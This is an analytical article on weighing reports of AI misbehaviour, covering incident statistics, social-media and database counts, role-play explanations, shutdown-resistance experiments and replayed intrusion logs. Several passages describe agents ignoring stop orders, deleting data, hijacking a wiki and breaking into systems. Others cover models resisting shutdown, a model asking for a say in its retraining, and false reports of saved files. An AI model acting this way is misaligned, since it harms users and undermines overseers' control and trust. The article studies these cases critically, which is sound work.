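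Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act goes further, obliging companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act requires these reports "without undue delay". The deadlines Nolan gives, 15 days or two for the most severe cases, come from the code of practice that accompanies it. The Act defines a serious incident by results such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so spam on a nearly inactive wiki may not count. Benton (2026) reports in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* that some members of the European Parliament wanted the AI Office to use its new powers instead of letting companies report on themselves.

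Reports under Article 55 go to the regulator, not the public. On September 7 the European Commission confirmed that it had received one from OpenAI about the wiki but wouldn't say when, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the report had arrived before or after the Reuters story.

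## How often the behaviour occurs

Even when a report is genuine and the system's developer is known, the behaviour might happen daily or might have happened only once in a hundred million conversations. The obvious way to find out is to run the system again.

### Reproducing a reply

A second run is informative only if it repeats the conditions of the first, and outsiders can rarely arrange that.

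| What must match | Why outsiders rarely have it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Companies update a model without changing its public name, and retire old versions |
| Hidden instructions | Operators seldom publish them, and saved memories stay in the poster's account |
| Earlier turns | A screenshot usually shows only the last few messages |
| Tools | The files, emails and web pages that an agent read may have changed since |
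| Sampling settings | Chatbot websites usually don't show them |

Temperature, the main sampling setting, controls how often the software picks a less probable token. Halving it squares the odds between any two tokens. If a strange reply begins with a token that has odds of 1 to 99 against the usual one at the poster's temperature, the odds at half that temperature are 1 to 9,801. A tester who wrongly guesses the lower temperature could therefore see the strange reply about a hundred times less often than the poster.

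A model can also give different answers under the same conditions, even when it only has to pick a label from a list. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which eight models each classified the same incident reports three times. The most consistent model, Claude Opus 4.6, repeated its answer 94% of the time on average, while the least consistent, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so 69% of the time.

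A tester needs many trials, each in a new conversation with memory switched off so that one trial can't affect the next. It also helps to decide beforehand what counts as a recurrence, because a model will almost never repeat a long reply word for word. A model that made a threat, for example, might make another in different words.

Suppose the behaviour has probability $p$ in each trial. The chance that it fails to appear in all of $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing nothing:

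$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if the behaviour never recurs in $n$ trials, its rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. After 300 failed attempts to reproduce the behaviour, a tester can say that the rate is probably below 1%, but it could still be one in 10,000. At that rate, a tester running 300 trials would see nothing 97% of the time.

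Failed attempts to reproduce a behaviour count more against a report the more often the poster says the behaviour happens. If someone says that a chatbot threatens them about half the time they ask a certain question, ten failures in a row nearly refute the claim, because the chance of that would be about 1 in 1,000 if the claim were true. But even 300 failures barely weaken a claim that it happened once. Failures also count only for the conditions tested, so trials without the poster's custom instructions are weak evidence of what the chatbot does with them.

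A successful reproduction is more informative, since it shows that the model can behave this way without the poster's involvement, but it still gives only a rough estimate of the rate. Three recurrences in 300 trials, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. If someone reports the three recurrences but not the number of trials, readers can't estimate the rate at all.

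### Rare replies among many users

If a billion people each have one conversation a day with a chatbot, a reply that occurs once in ten million conversations will appear about 100 times a day. Any one of those people would wait about 27,000 years, on average, to see it, and a tester would need 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of getting it even once. A reply can therefore occur many times a day and still be too rare for any outsider to reproduce.

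This is a good reason not to call people liars just because nobody else can get the same result, and an equally good reason not to infer a high rate from a steady supply of examples. If one in a hundred of the people who got this reply posted it, a new, honest screenshot would appear every day. Anyone following an account that collected them would see seven a week and might well conclude that the chatbot gives this reply all the time.

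An agent can take many actions in a single task, so rare failures have more chances to happen. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going badly wrong, an agent that takes 500 actions has about a 5% chance of at least one such failure.

Calculating a rate requires both the number of times the behaviour happened and the number of times it could have happened. A provider can get both by searching a random sample of its logs. Outsiders usually have only the cases that people chose to post.

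### Counting cases on X

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London tried to find out how much can be learned from those posts. The British government's AI Security Institute funded the project. The researchers use "scheming" to mean an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers don't share, but they also counted "scheming-related" cases, in which the behaviour was only covert or only contrary to what people wanted.

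They collected 3,391,950 posts published on X between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026. Each post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or a shocked reaction, and include an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap, fast language model then discarded 94.6% of the posts. Its instructions were to keep anything borderline, and 183,420 posts remained. (The paper's abstract calls all of these transcripts, but at least one that made it into the final results didn't contain one.)

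Claude Opus 4.6 read the remaining posts, including the text in their images, and scored each from 0 to 9. The 895 posts that scored 5 or more counted as credible. To score a 5, a post needed a transcript or screenshot with clear evidence of behaviour that looked covert or contrary to what people wanted, and a mundane explanation had to be less plausible. A post could still get a 5 if its evidence was partial or there were some doubts about its credibility.

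Many of these posts described the same events. Software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that mentioned the same product and the same kind of act within 60 days. The largest group contained 112 posts about an OpenClaw agent that ignored orders to stop clearing out the inbox of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta. After a manual review of every group of three or more posts, 698 incidents remained. The word "manual" may overstate how much of the review people did, because the appendix names Claude Opus 4.6 as the software for this step.

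The review also introduced some duplicates. It split five posts about Replit, a coding service, into five incidents. According to the paper's descriptions, two were later reports of events already on the list, and another was a round-up of several companies' failures. One of the original events, the deletion of a company's database during a code freeze, appears to be a well-known case from July 2025, three months before the study period began. A few errors like these hardly change a total of 698, but nobody reviewed the groups of two posts.

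The accuracy of the scoring matters more. The researchers tested it on 52 posts that two human experts had also scored. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude agreed with their consensus at 0.77. That is a good result, but only about one in 200 of the real posts scored 5 or more, and when true cases are that rare, even a small error rate can mean that a large share of the high scores are mistakes. If Claude wrongly passed one in 500 of the poor posts, about 365 of the 895 that passed would be mistakes. A test on 52 posts can't rule that out, because by the rule of three, even a perfect score would be consistent with an error rate of nearly 6%. The real rate must be far lower, since most of the posts were probably easy to reject, but the test was too small to show how much lower.

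Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, only one scored 8, and none scored 9. The incident that scored 8 was MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh. The researchers attributed it to the agent rather than to malicious prompting, partly because of the personality file that the operator published. Their explanation is the more likely one, but even the best-supported case in the collection depends partly on an anonymous operator's word.

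### Forgeries and prompting

Shaffer Shane and his co-authors acknowledged that some of their incidents might be fake. Their main protection was instructing Claude to reject jokes, scams and promotional posts, to judge whether the evidence was plausible, and to choose the lower score when in doubt. They also looked into the background of some cases. These steps should remove clumsy fakes and obvious satire, but a model that sees only a screenshot can't detect that someone edited the page in a browser.

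Some people consider shared links stronger evidence, arguing that nobody can doctor them. That is largely true of the text itself, but a link can leave out the custom instructions that produced it.

Claude had to give a 0 to any behaviour that the user had deliberately engineered, unless the model went further than the prompt explained, and to discount long role-play about AI sentience. These rules have the same weakness, because Claude could apply them only to prompting that was visible in the post. If someone had told an agent the day before to ignore its next instruction, and the post left this out, the agent's behaviour would look like spontaneous disobedience.

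The researchers compared their collection to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients report side effects of medicines. The comparison is fair. No one can vouch for every Yellow Card or work out from the cards what share of patients had a reaction, but a cluster of similar reports is a good reason to investigate a drug.

### What the fivefold rise shows

The study's most quoted finding is that incidents rose 4.9-fold between the first and last months of the period. The researchers also counted two broader sets of posts to check whether the rise only reflected people posting more.

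| | First month | Last month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts mentioning AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

Credible incidents rose from 0.2% to 0.6% of the posts that passed the first screening. If X had only become busier, or people had only complained more about AI, all three figures should have grown by about the same factor, and this share should have stayed about the same. The rise was also far too large to be due to chance.

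The comparison doesn't show that any model became more likely to misbehave. People were using many more agents by the end of the period, partly because OpenClaw had become popular. An agent that deletes a folder also leaves much clearer evidence than a chatbot that says something sinister, so a shift from chatbots to agents would increase the share of posts that scored 5 or more. If, for example, people ran six times as many agents in the last month as in the first, and each run was a fifth less likely to go wrong, incidents would still have risen 4.8-fold.

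People may also have become more willing to post good evidence. A programmer who had seen 112 posts about Yue's inbox would know that a log of an agent ignoring orders was worth sharing and which part to photograph. The broader counts wouldn't show this change, because the same person might previously have posted a complaint with a less useful picture and still been counted.

Forgery is a less convincing explanation. To account for the whole rise, forgers would have had to produce about eight more fakes a day good enough to fool Claude. Most of the paper's examples, such as a coding assistant that claimed to have saved some files, are also rather dull for a hoax. Still, forgeries could account for part of the rise.

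The Centre has continued the count through its Loss of Control Observatory. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives 306 incidents for July, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 for the year so far. The near-doubling partly reflects an unusually quiet June. Excluding June and July leaves 1,200 incidents, an average of at least 200 a month for the rest of the year so far. July's total was also slightly below the 319 recorded in the last month of the original study, though the two are comparable only if the counting method has not changed.

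Both totals also depend on who posts. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions*, software developers using AI at work posted most of the 2026 cases. Some cases come from other settings. In one, an OpenClaw agent apparently removed a stranger from a gym class waiting list so that its user could have the place. But a nurse or a civil servant whose AI system misbehaves is probably less likely than a developer to post the log on X, and may not be allowed to.

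### A critic's percentage

The writer Satyen K. Bordoloi criticised the study on the Indian site Sify. He divided 698 by roughly 180,000, got about 0.39%, and concluded that AI systems don't scheme the other 99.61% of the time. He argued that the rate among ordinary conversations must be insignificant, since the posts were already a selection of strange behaviour.

He was right that people had selected the posts, but his percentage doesn't measure how often AI systems behave this way. The 183,420 posts had already passed a first screening, and one that then scored below 5 might show a real deception with too little evidence, so it can't be counted as a case of an AI system behaving well.

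The nearest thing to a reply is in the paper itself, which states that the method can't supply the total number of interactions and so can't establish how prone models are to scheme. Shaffer Shane and his colleagues also wrote that the true rate was almost certainly higher than their data suggested, partly because many people who see unexpected behaviour may not report it. They are surely right that there were more than 698 cases, but how many more depends on a figure that nobody outside the companies has. Take a billion conversations a day for the five months of the study. If one in 1,000 people who met such behaviour posted good evidence of it on X, it occurred in about one conversation in 220,000. If one in 100,000 did, it occurred in one in 2,200. (For coding agents alone the rate would be higher, because they account for many of the cases and a small share of the conversations.)

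Bordoloi suggested studying a random sample of ordinary chats instead, perhaps those of 100 users. A random sample is the right kind of evidence, but 100 users would be too few. If each had one conversation a day for five months, the sample would contain about 15,000 conversations. Finding no cases of the behaviour in them would only show that the rate was probably below one in 5,000.

He also objected that Shambaugh's attacker might have been following its operator's orders, which remains possible, and that the word "scheming" implies a humanlike intention. The second objection is about how to interpret the cases, and it would apply however many there were.

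### Incident databases

Journalists and policymakers often get their numbers from public databases of AI incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs one that software compiles from the news. According to OECD's *Event Registry data*, the software takes a sentence and two names in it, such as a carmaker and its driving system, and classifies whether the sentence describes an AI incident involving both. This is a reasonable way to find news about incidents, but it doesn't check whether the news is true or whether two articles describe the same event.

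The monitor has at least three AI-written entries for the takeover of the German wiki. The takeover happened in May and June 2026, and Willison traces the agents' first test edits, on another wiki, to May 11. But OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* places the takeover in spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* dates its start to May 2023. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* combines it with the attack on Hugging Face. The model may have filled in the wrong years because news stories gave only "this spring" or "May".

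Someone counting entries would find three incidents over three years, and might conclude that agents had been taking over websites since 2023. A more sceptical reader might notice that OpenAI had no such agents in 2023 and dismiss a true story as invented. Each entry carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views, and the text is marked as AI-generated, but readers can't learn from either warning that the date is wrong.

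The monitor also lists research about incidents as incidents. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* is an entry for the Centre's study, based on coverage by Greek news sites, NDTV and a site called End Time Headlines, among others. The software classified one article as describing a "hazard", because it found no direct harm in it, and the others as describing an actual incident, though all covered the same 698 cases. In August the monitor added an entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), for the observatory's July count.

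The AI Incident Database relies on human editors, who are more careful about duplicates and uncertain claims. Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that the database records public allegations of harm without ruling on every factual claim. Editors add later articles and lawsuits about an event to its existing entry, and use "reportedly" or "allegedly" where the evidence calls for it. The wiki takeover therefore has a single main entry, *Incident 1668*, with the correct date of May 24, 2026 and three sources.

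This entry has faults too. It lists the wiki, a website, as one of the AI systems involved, and it describes the agents as "apparently linked to OpenAI", although OpenAI has acknowledged that they were its own. Such caution protects people from false accusations, but when most titles contain "reportedly", the word does little to separate strong cases from weak ones. Its absence can be more informative. For instance, the editors left it out of the titles of two cases in which courts had sanctioned lawyers over AI-invented citations.

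Even in a carefully edited database, the number of entries doesn't measure how often a behaviour occurs. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database gained 148 incidents between May and July. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton became curious about AI-generated election videos there and searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

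The database also lacks most of the incidents the observatory finds. Only 11 of the 148 were in the group for agents and cybersecurity, while the observatory counted 464 incidents in June and July alone. One of the 11 was the clearing of Yue's inbox, which happened in February and was widely reported but was still not in the database in March.

Charts built on these entries involve further judgement. MIT's tracker uses language models to rate how serious each incident in the AI Incident Database was. When two human experts independently rated ten of the incidents, their agreement on severity was only 0.31 on the scale used to test Claude's scoring of the X posts. With so little agreement between people, a small rise in average severity on such a chart could easily come from the ratings rather than the incidents.

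## What a genuine case shows about the system

Even when a record is authentic and the named model did what it shows, people can draw four different conclusions from it: that the system can behave this way, that it tends to behave this way in ordinary use, that it has a goal of its own, or that it has experiences.

One genuine case of a chatbot threatening a user is enough to show that the system can do it, however many polite replies it has given. But the case shows this only for that version of the model, with the instructions, tools and earlier messages it had at the time. For example, Marks and his co-authors found that Claude Opus 4 can plan to make paperclips in secret when somebody else has written the start of its reasoning.

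Showing that an AI system tends to behave a certain way requires measuring how often it does so in normal use. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system might try to prevent its own shutdown without knowing how, or know how but never try unless someone asks. Researchers who search for bad behaviour mostly learn what a system can do. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from UK AISI, the British government institute where Summerfield and his colleagues work, notes the criticism that deliberate searching leaves it unclear how often the behaviour occurs "in the wild". Viral posts don't show that frequency either.

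To show that a system has a particular goal, investigators need evidence that its behaviour changes in the way that goal predicts. A man who walks to the station every morning may want to catch a train or only to buy coffee on the platform. Watching him longer won't settle which, but closing the coffee stall and seeing whether he still comes might. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, similarly argues that a worrying action by an AI doesn't by itself establish bad intent, because confusion can produce the same action. Investigators therefore need to work out the possible causes before they can test them.

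For experiences, researchers don't agree on what evidence would be enough.

### Explanations that need no hidden goal

The most ordinary explanation for a system's behaviour is that somebody told it to behave that way. One can test this by deleting the instruction and running the system again. Summerfield and his colleagues criticise a study of "sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance, because the researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. The model did so, as an entirely obedient model would.

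Instructions can also conflict. An operator may tell an agent to finish a job and to stop when asked, without saying which matters more. If the agent is then asked to stop before the job is done, it has to break one of the instructions. Repeating the task with the priority stated, or with the conflict removed, tests whether the conflict caused the behaviour.

A prompt may also suggest a role for the chatbot to play. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) treat a chatbot as playing a character, as Marks and his co-authors do, and add that the user can change the character without meaning to. The roles come from the training text, which contains many stories about rejected lovers and computers that turn on their makers. On this account, Microsoft's Bing chatbot was continuing a familiar kind of scene when it told a user in 2023 that it would probably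 choose its own survival over his.

Repeating a theme from the training text is similar to playing a role, but the test for it is slightly different. It keeps the same kind of decision and removes the familiar story. Summerfield and his colleagues suggest testing a model that is told to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better. If it wavers between desserts as often as other models waver between finishing a task and shutting down, the shutdown theme explains very little of their behaviour.

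A case from 2024 shows how these explanations mix. A user pretended to whisper to Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, and told it that nobody would see its reply if it whispered back. He asked for a story about its situation and warned it not to name any company in case somebody started watching. The model wrote about an AI that was under constant scrutiny and longed to be free. When asked more questions, it described itself as conscious and asked for a say in any retraining. When the user claimed that a company might delete it, it wrote that it was frightened. The user found this so unsettling that he asked other people not to try that part.

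The opening prompt didn't mention consciousness, but it supplied the secrecy, the watchers and the request for a story. A claim to be conscious is an obvious next step in a story about an AI with a secret. The later questions then treated the story's claims as true.

Another person sent the same opening to a Claude Sonnet model in several separate chats. One reply was a refusal, one was a tale about an oracle, and two had contented narrators who wanted to serve people or live up to their makers' ethics. With a different request, this person got an equally fluent account of how an emotionless Claude had crafted its answers to suit the story. Both results are roughly what we would expect if the model was role-playing. The comparison is imperfect because Sonnet was a smaller model and ran on a website with its own hidden instructions. But the first user had mostly set the randomness to zero,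 which makes a model's character look more settled than it is.

Running the same request again is a useful test in itself. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot asked to think of an object for a game of twenty questions. If the user regenerates the final reply, in which the chatbot reveals the object, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, so it can't have picked one at the start. The same test should work on a chatbot that confesses to a long-held plan. If it describes a different plan each time the reply is regenerated, it probably didn't have one before.

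They also suggest a way to tell kinds of falsehood apart. A model that is making something up will give varied answers when asked repeatedly, while a model with outdated information will repeat the same mistake. A model playing a deceiver may also repeat itself, but it has to tell different people different lies, because each lie must fit what that person already knows. An investigator can check for this by posing as two people and comparing the answers.

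The role-play account has limits. "Role play with large language models" is mainly about models that haven't yet been trained to be assistants, and it leaves open how well the account applies after that training. It also cites research in which some training on human ratings made models express more desire for self-preservation, not less. If a character appears whatever the prompt, calling it a role no longer predicts that it will disappear when the prompt changes. Almost any behaviour can be called role-play after the fact, so the label is useful only when it predicts how changing the prompt will change the behaviour.

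### When pretending has consequences

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks whether an agent's words have real causes and real effects. His example is an agent that says it hates the cryptocurrency site its user makes it build. If it really is building one, complains more when the site has more bugs, and avoids cryptocurrency when the user later offers it a choice of projects, then "annoyed" is a fair description of the agent. Whether it feels anything is a separate question for philosophers.

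He compares this to someone who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair so faithfully that he raises a horde, defeats the police and overthrows the mayor, at which point it hardly matters that he was acting.

Some of the Moltbook posts Alexander looked at fail this test. In one, an agent thanked another for a tip that had ended its habit of debating software design for weeks. Alexander took this for a good example of a real effect until he realized that the weeks of debate had never happened, because no AI at the time could think about such a problem for that long and these agents had existed for only a few weeks.

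MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh clearly passes the half of the test about effects, because it named a real person and persuaded some readers. Shanahan and his colleagues had anticipated this sort of case when they wrote that someone tricked into sending real money to a real bank account would get little comfort from hearing that the chatbot was only playing a part.

The harm is enough reason to stop an agent or warn people about it, whatever caused its behaviour. The cause matters more when deciding how to fix the behaviour. Clearer instructions will fix a conflict between instructions, and removing the cue that led a model to play a role may stop it playing that role, but neither would do much about a goal that the model keeps from one situation to the next.

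### The comparison with talking apes

In the 1960s and 1970s several researchers tried to teach sign language to apes. In the most famous result, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Nobody had worked out how often she would have produced an apt pair of signs by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", 16 signs, consisted of jumbled, repeated demands for an orange. Funding for the field soon disappeared.

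Summerfield and colleagues think that research on AI scheming has repeated some of these mistakes. They say it has too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, vague theories, and words like "pretending" that assume a humanlike mind. One example they give is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and claimed to be blind so that he would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing because the model couldn't. OpenAI never published the full prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much else the researcher supplied.

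They also object to tests that place a model in a fictional company, block every honest way to reach its goal, and then report that it acted dishonestly. They compare the model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly, but whose performance doesn't show what he wants or how he will behave offstage.

This criticism is fair for conclusions about goals and tendencies, but weaker for conclusions about ability. A model that will blackmail someone in a contrived story can write blackmail, and a company about to give it access to staff email ought to know that. The comparison with actors also fits agents less well, because an agent really runs its commands instead of pretending to.

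When *Lessons from a Chimp* came out in July 2025, most of the evidence of AI misbehaviour came from staged scenarios. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a wiki and broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had written a scenario to tempt them into doing either. These incidents refute the complaint that such behaviour happens only in fiction, but they don't establish what the agents were trying to achieve.

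There is one respect in which AI researchers are much better off than Terrace was. Nobody could return Nim to the moment before a sign and change what the trainer was doing. With a language model, anyone who has the full input can replay the same moment a thousand times with one detail altered. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a 2026 account of several such investigations, describes this as by far the most effective way to test a suspected motive. It adds that an edit may change more than the investigator intended, so it's best to have several different methods agree. (In one case DeepSeek's R1 model had deceived people, and the explanation turned out to be consistency with earlier behaviour that the researchers had written for it.)

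### The shutdown tests

The dispute over whether models resist being switched off is a good example of this method, because the two sides ran nearly the same experiment. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, reported that some models interfered with their own shutdown.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes how Palisade tested 13 models. Each model worked through a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 did so in 88% to 95% of runs.

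Researchers at Google DeepMind then built a similar test for their company's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, counts the model as complying only if its very next step was to run the command, which is a stricter measure than Palisade's.

| What the model had been told | Resisted shutdown (Palisade) | Complied at once (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
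|---|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 88% to 95% for o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown | GPT-5 0%, o3 2%, Grok 4 72% | 84% |
| That shutdown comes before everything else | Grok 4 2% | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | Not reported | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, with the shutdown moved to after the maths | Not reported | 100% |

In the other 93% of runs, Gemini often tried to hand in its answers early or save its work. Palisade wouldn't have counted this as resistance, so 93% isn't the rate at which Gemini sabotaged the shutdown.

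The last two rows are the most informative. If Gemini had resisted because it wanted to survive, news of its deletion should have made it resist more, and finishing the maths should have made no difference. Instead it complied in all 1,000 runs, so the true rate of resistance under those conditions is probably below 0.3%. o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the same instructions, in 500 runs each.

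Gemini's written reasoning fits this too. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply without advance notice, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Among the rarer failures after it had been told to allow a shutdown, the share was 89%. (Another copy of Gemini did this sorting, and people checked a sample.)

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small replication by a participant who had a week to do it. When the participant ran Palisade's code, o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs despite being instructed to allow it. Palisade had found resistance in 23.4% of about 1,000 runs, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. With Google DeepMind's wording, the model didn't resist in any of 100 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

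Palisade replied that it had never claimed the models had a survival drive. Its director, Jeffrey Ladish, attributes the behaviour to a strong drive to complete the task, according to *All Compute Is Food*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. So the two groups largely agree about the cause. They differ on how fully clearer instructions prevent the behaviour, because Palisade's own clarified instructions hadn't stopped every model. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own test and found that it worked less well than its own. One likely reason is that Google DeepMind had also told the model to keep running the command. Gemini had sometimes stopped doing anything, apparently because it took that to be the way to accept a shutdown.

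The harder disagreement is about whether "it only wanted to finish the task" is reassuring. A commenter on Google DeepMind's write-up argued that it isn't, because an AI can resist shutdown without valuing its own survival. Almost any task is easier to finish if the AI keeps running, and it has the same kind of reason to gather money or influence. An explicit instruction can block one such behaviour, but nobody can list them all in advance. One of the researchers replied that a model that gets its goals from its instructions is much less frightening than one with its own goals, because people can tell it that obeying its users comes first.

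Both are reasonable, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. It counts heavily against a survival drive strong enough to cause the original results. But it is almost no evidence against a weak preference for survival that any clear instruction overrides, because that would also have produced 100% compliance.

The original instructions may also have been clearer than "ambiguous" suggests. Another commenter compared them to telling someone to take a maths quiz and to hand over the pen if anyone asks for it. Few people would respond by hiding the pen. The researchers replied that the model's situation was more like an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early, and a sensible player suspects a trick. That explains the behaviour, but an agent that treats real orders as part of a game could do a lot of damage. The researchers say much the same, and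 call it a risk of accidents.

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophes from Palisade's results. He argues that Palisade tested only a single task, which involved no serious harm, that clearer instructions weakened the effect, and that most of the trouble came from Grok 4. The last point is a little overstated, because it holds when the order to allow shutdown is in the user's message, but Palisade got its 23.4% figure for o4-mini by putting the order in the system prompt. His other points are sound. The tests show that several models could get round a shutdown and often did so in this one setting. Someone would have to observe agents at work to learn how often they would do it there.

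Palisade itself wrote in December 2025 that behavioural research mostly produces existence proofs, from which we learn less than we would like about when and why models act as they do.

### Inferring a motive from full logs

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four intrusions by its Claude models during security tests. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's system and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them some, and they got into real organisations' systems.

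In July, Anthropic explained the first three cases by saying that the models apparently thought everything was a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September because the explanation relied on what the models said they believed.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful software package that 15 outside machines installed. In its reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as simulated. Anthropic showed the evidence the model had seen, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of it, and they judged 79% of that evidence to come from real systems. During the incident the model had drawn that conclusion at about 1% of its steps.

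Anthropic then edited the log and replayed it. When there were stronger signs that the target was real at the point where the model was about to settle on its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still went outside its permitted area in about 45% of replays, the same as before. If the model had done this because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, it should have done it less often once it doubted that. It gave up the original route only when told outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

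Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It had written in its reasoning that its target was a real company, and it attacked anyway. When Anthropic added a record showing that the company had been registered for years, the share of replays that touched the target fell only from 69% to 67%. A notice forbidding access cut the share to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. So this model's behaviour depended on whether it seemed to have permission. A reader could have guessed that from the original log, but needed the replays to show it.

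A single reassuring case is as poor a guide to how a model tends to behave as a single alarming one. A third model, which Anthropic hasn't released, stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. But when Anthropic replayed the log from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. A genuine screenshot of it stopping would have made the model look far more restrained than it was.

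Mythos 5 behaved this way partly because it tended to continue what it had already started. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's limits as the last thing the model read before deciding, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When three of its own steps came between the reminder and the decision, it stopped in 40%.

Anthropic describes many of these methods' weaknesses. Asking a model about its motives is unreliable. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when told that the answer was private. Other AI models did much of the grading, and a model's excuses can mislead an AI judge. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions with access to the model's reasoning and about 50% without it.

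Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but it found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task. The second finding is more favourable to Anthropic, so it deserves more caution. It fits the replays, in which the models mostly kept trying to complete the exercise. But the replays mainly tested the effects of realism, permission and reminders, and a test designed to expose some other goal might have had a different result. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, and METR is investigating all four cases, so outsiders will be able to check some of this.

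The assessment also illustrates the difference between how a model behaves in one setting and how it behaves in general. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. The program running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise when customers use its models. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, which may well be right, but the simulated runs can't confirm or refute that.

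### Reports of experience

Henry Shevlin posted an email he had received from an AI agent and remarked that it would have seemed like science fiction a couple of years earlier. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, replied that in a way it was still science fiction, and that chatbots had simply become fluent at writing it. In the exchange that followed, which Landymore quotes, Shevlin explained that he meant receiving a thoughtful email from an autonomous agent, not that the agent was conscious. Birch answered that Claude had in effect been told to play an assistant that is humble, curious and unsure whether it is conscious, and that it could equally well play something dramatically different.

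Birch had made the underlying argument in a 2023 essay for the magazine Aeon, written with Kristin Andrews, another philosopher who studies animal minds. If an injured octopus tends its wound and avoids the place where it got hurt, that is some evidence of pain, partly because the octopus has never read a description of pain. A language model is trained on millions of such descriptions, and its training rewarded producing what a person would write, so it can produce the signs that people associate with feeling whether or not it feels anything.

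A model without an inner life is about as likely to produce a moving description of one as a model that has one. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the description barely changes the odds that the model has an inner life, in either direction. Shanahan and his colleagues wrote that there is "no-one at home" in such a system, and they may be right, but their twenty-questions test can't show it. A chatbot's denial is no better as evidence, since companies have often trained their models to deny having feelings.

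The most interesting evidence on the other side comes from Cameron Berg, who later received the "Isabella Cognita" email. In 2025 he and two colleagues told models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to keep focusing on their own attention, then asked what, if anything, they were experiencing. The models described an experience in most trials. Most of them almost never did so in the control conditions, which included writing about history and about ideas of consciousness.

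The researchers then took an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and adjusted internal features that other work had linked to deception and role-play. The model reported experience in 96% of trials with those features turned down and in 16% with them turned up. If the reports were a performance, they should have become rarer with the features turned down. Turning the features down also made the model's answers to factual questions more truthful.

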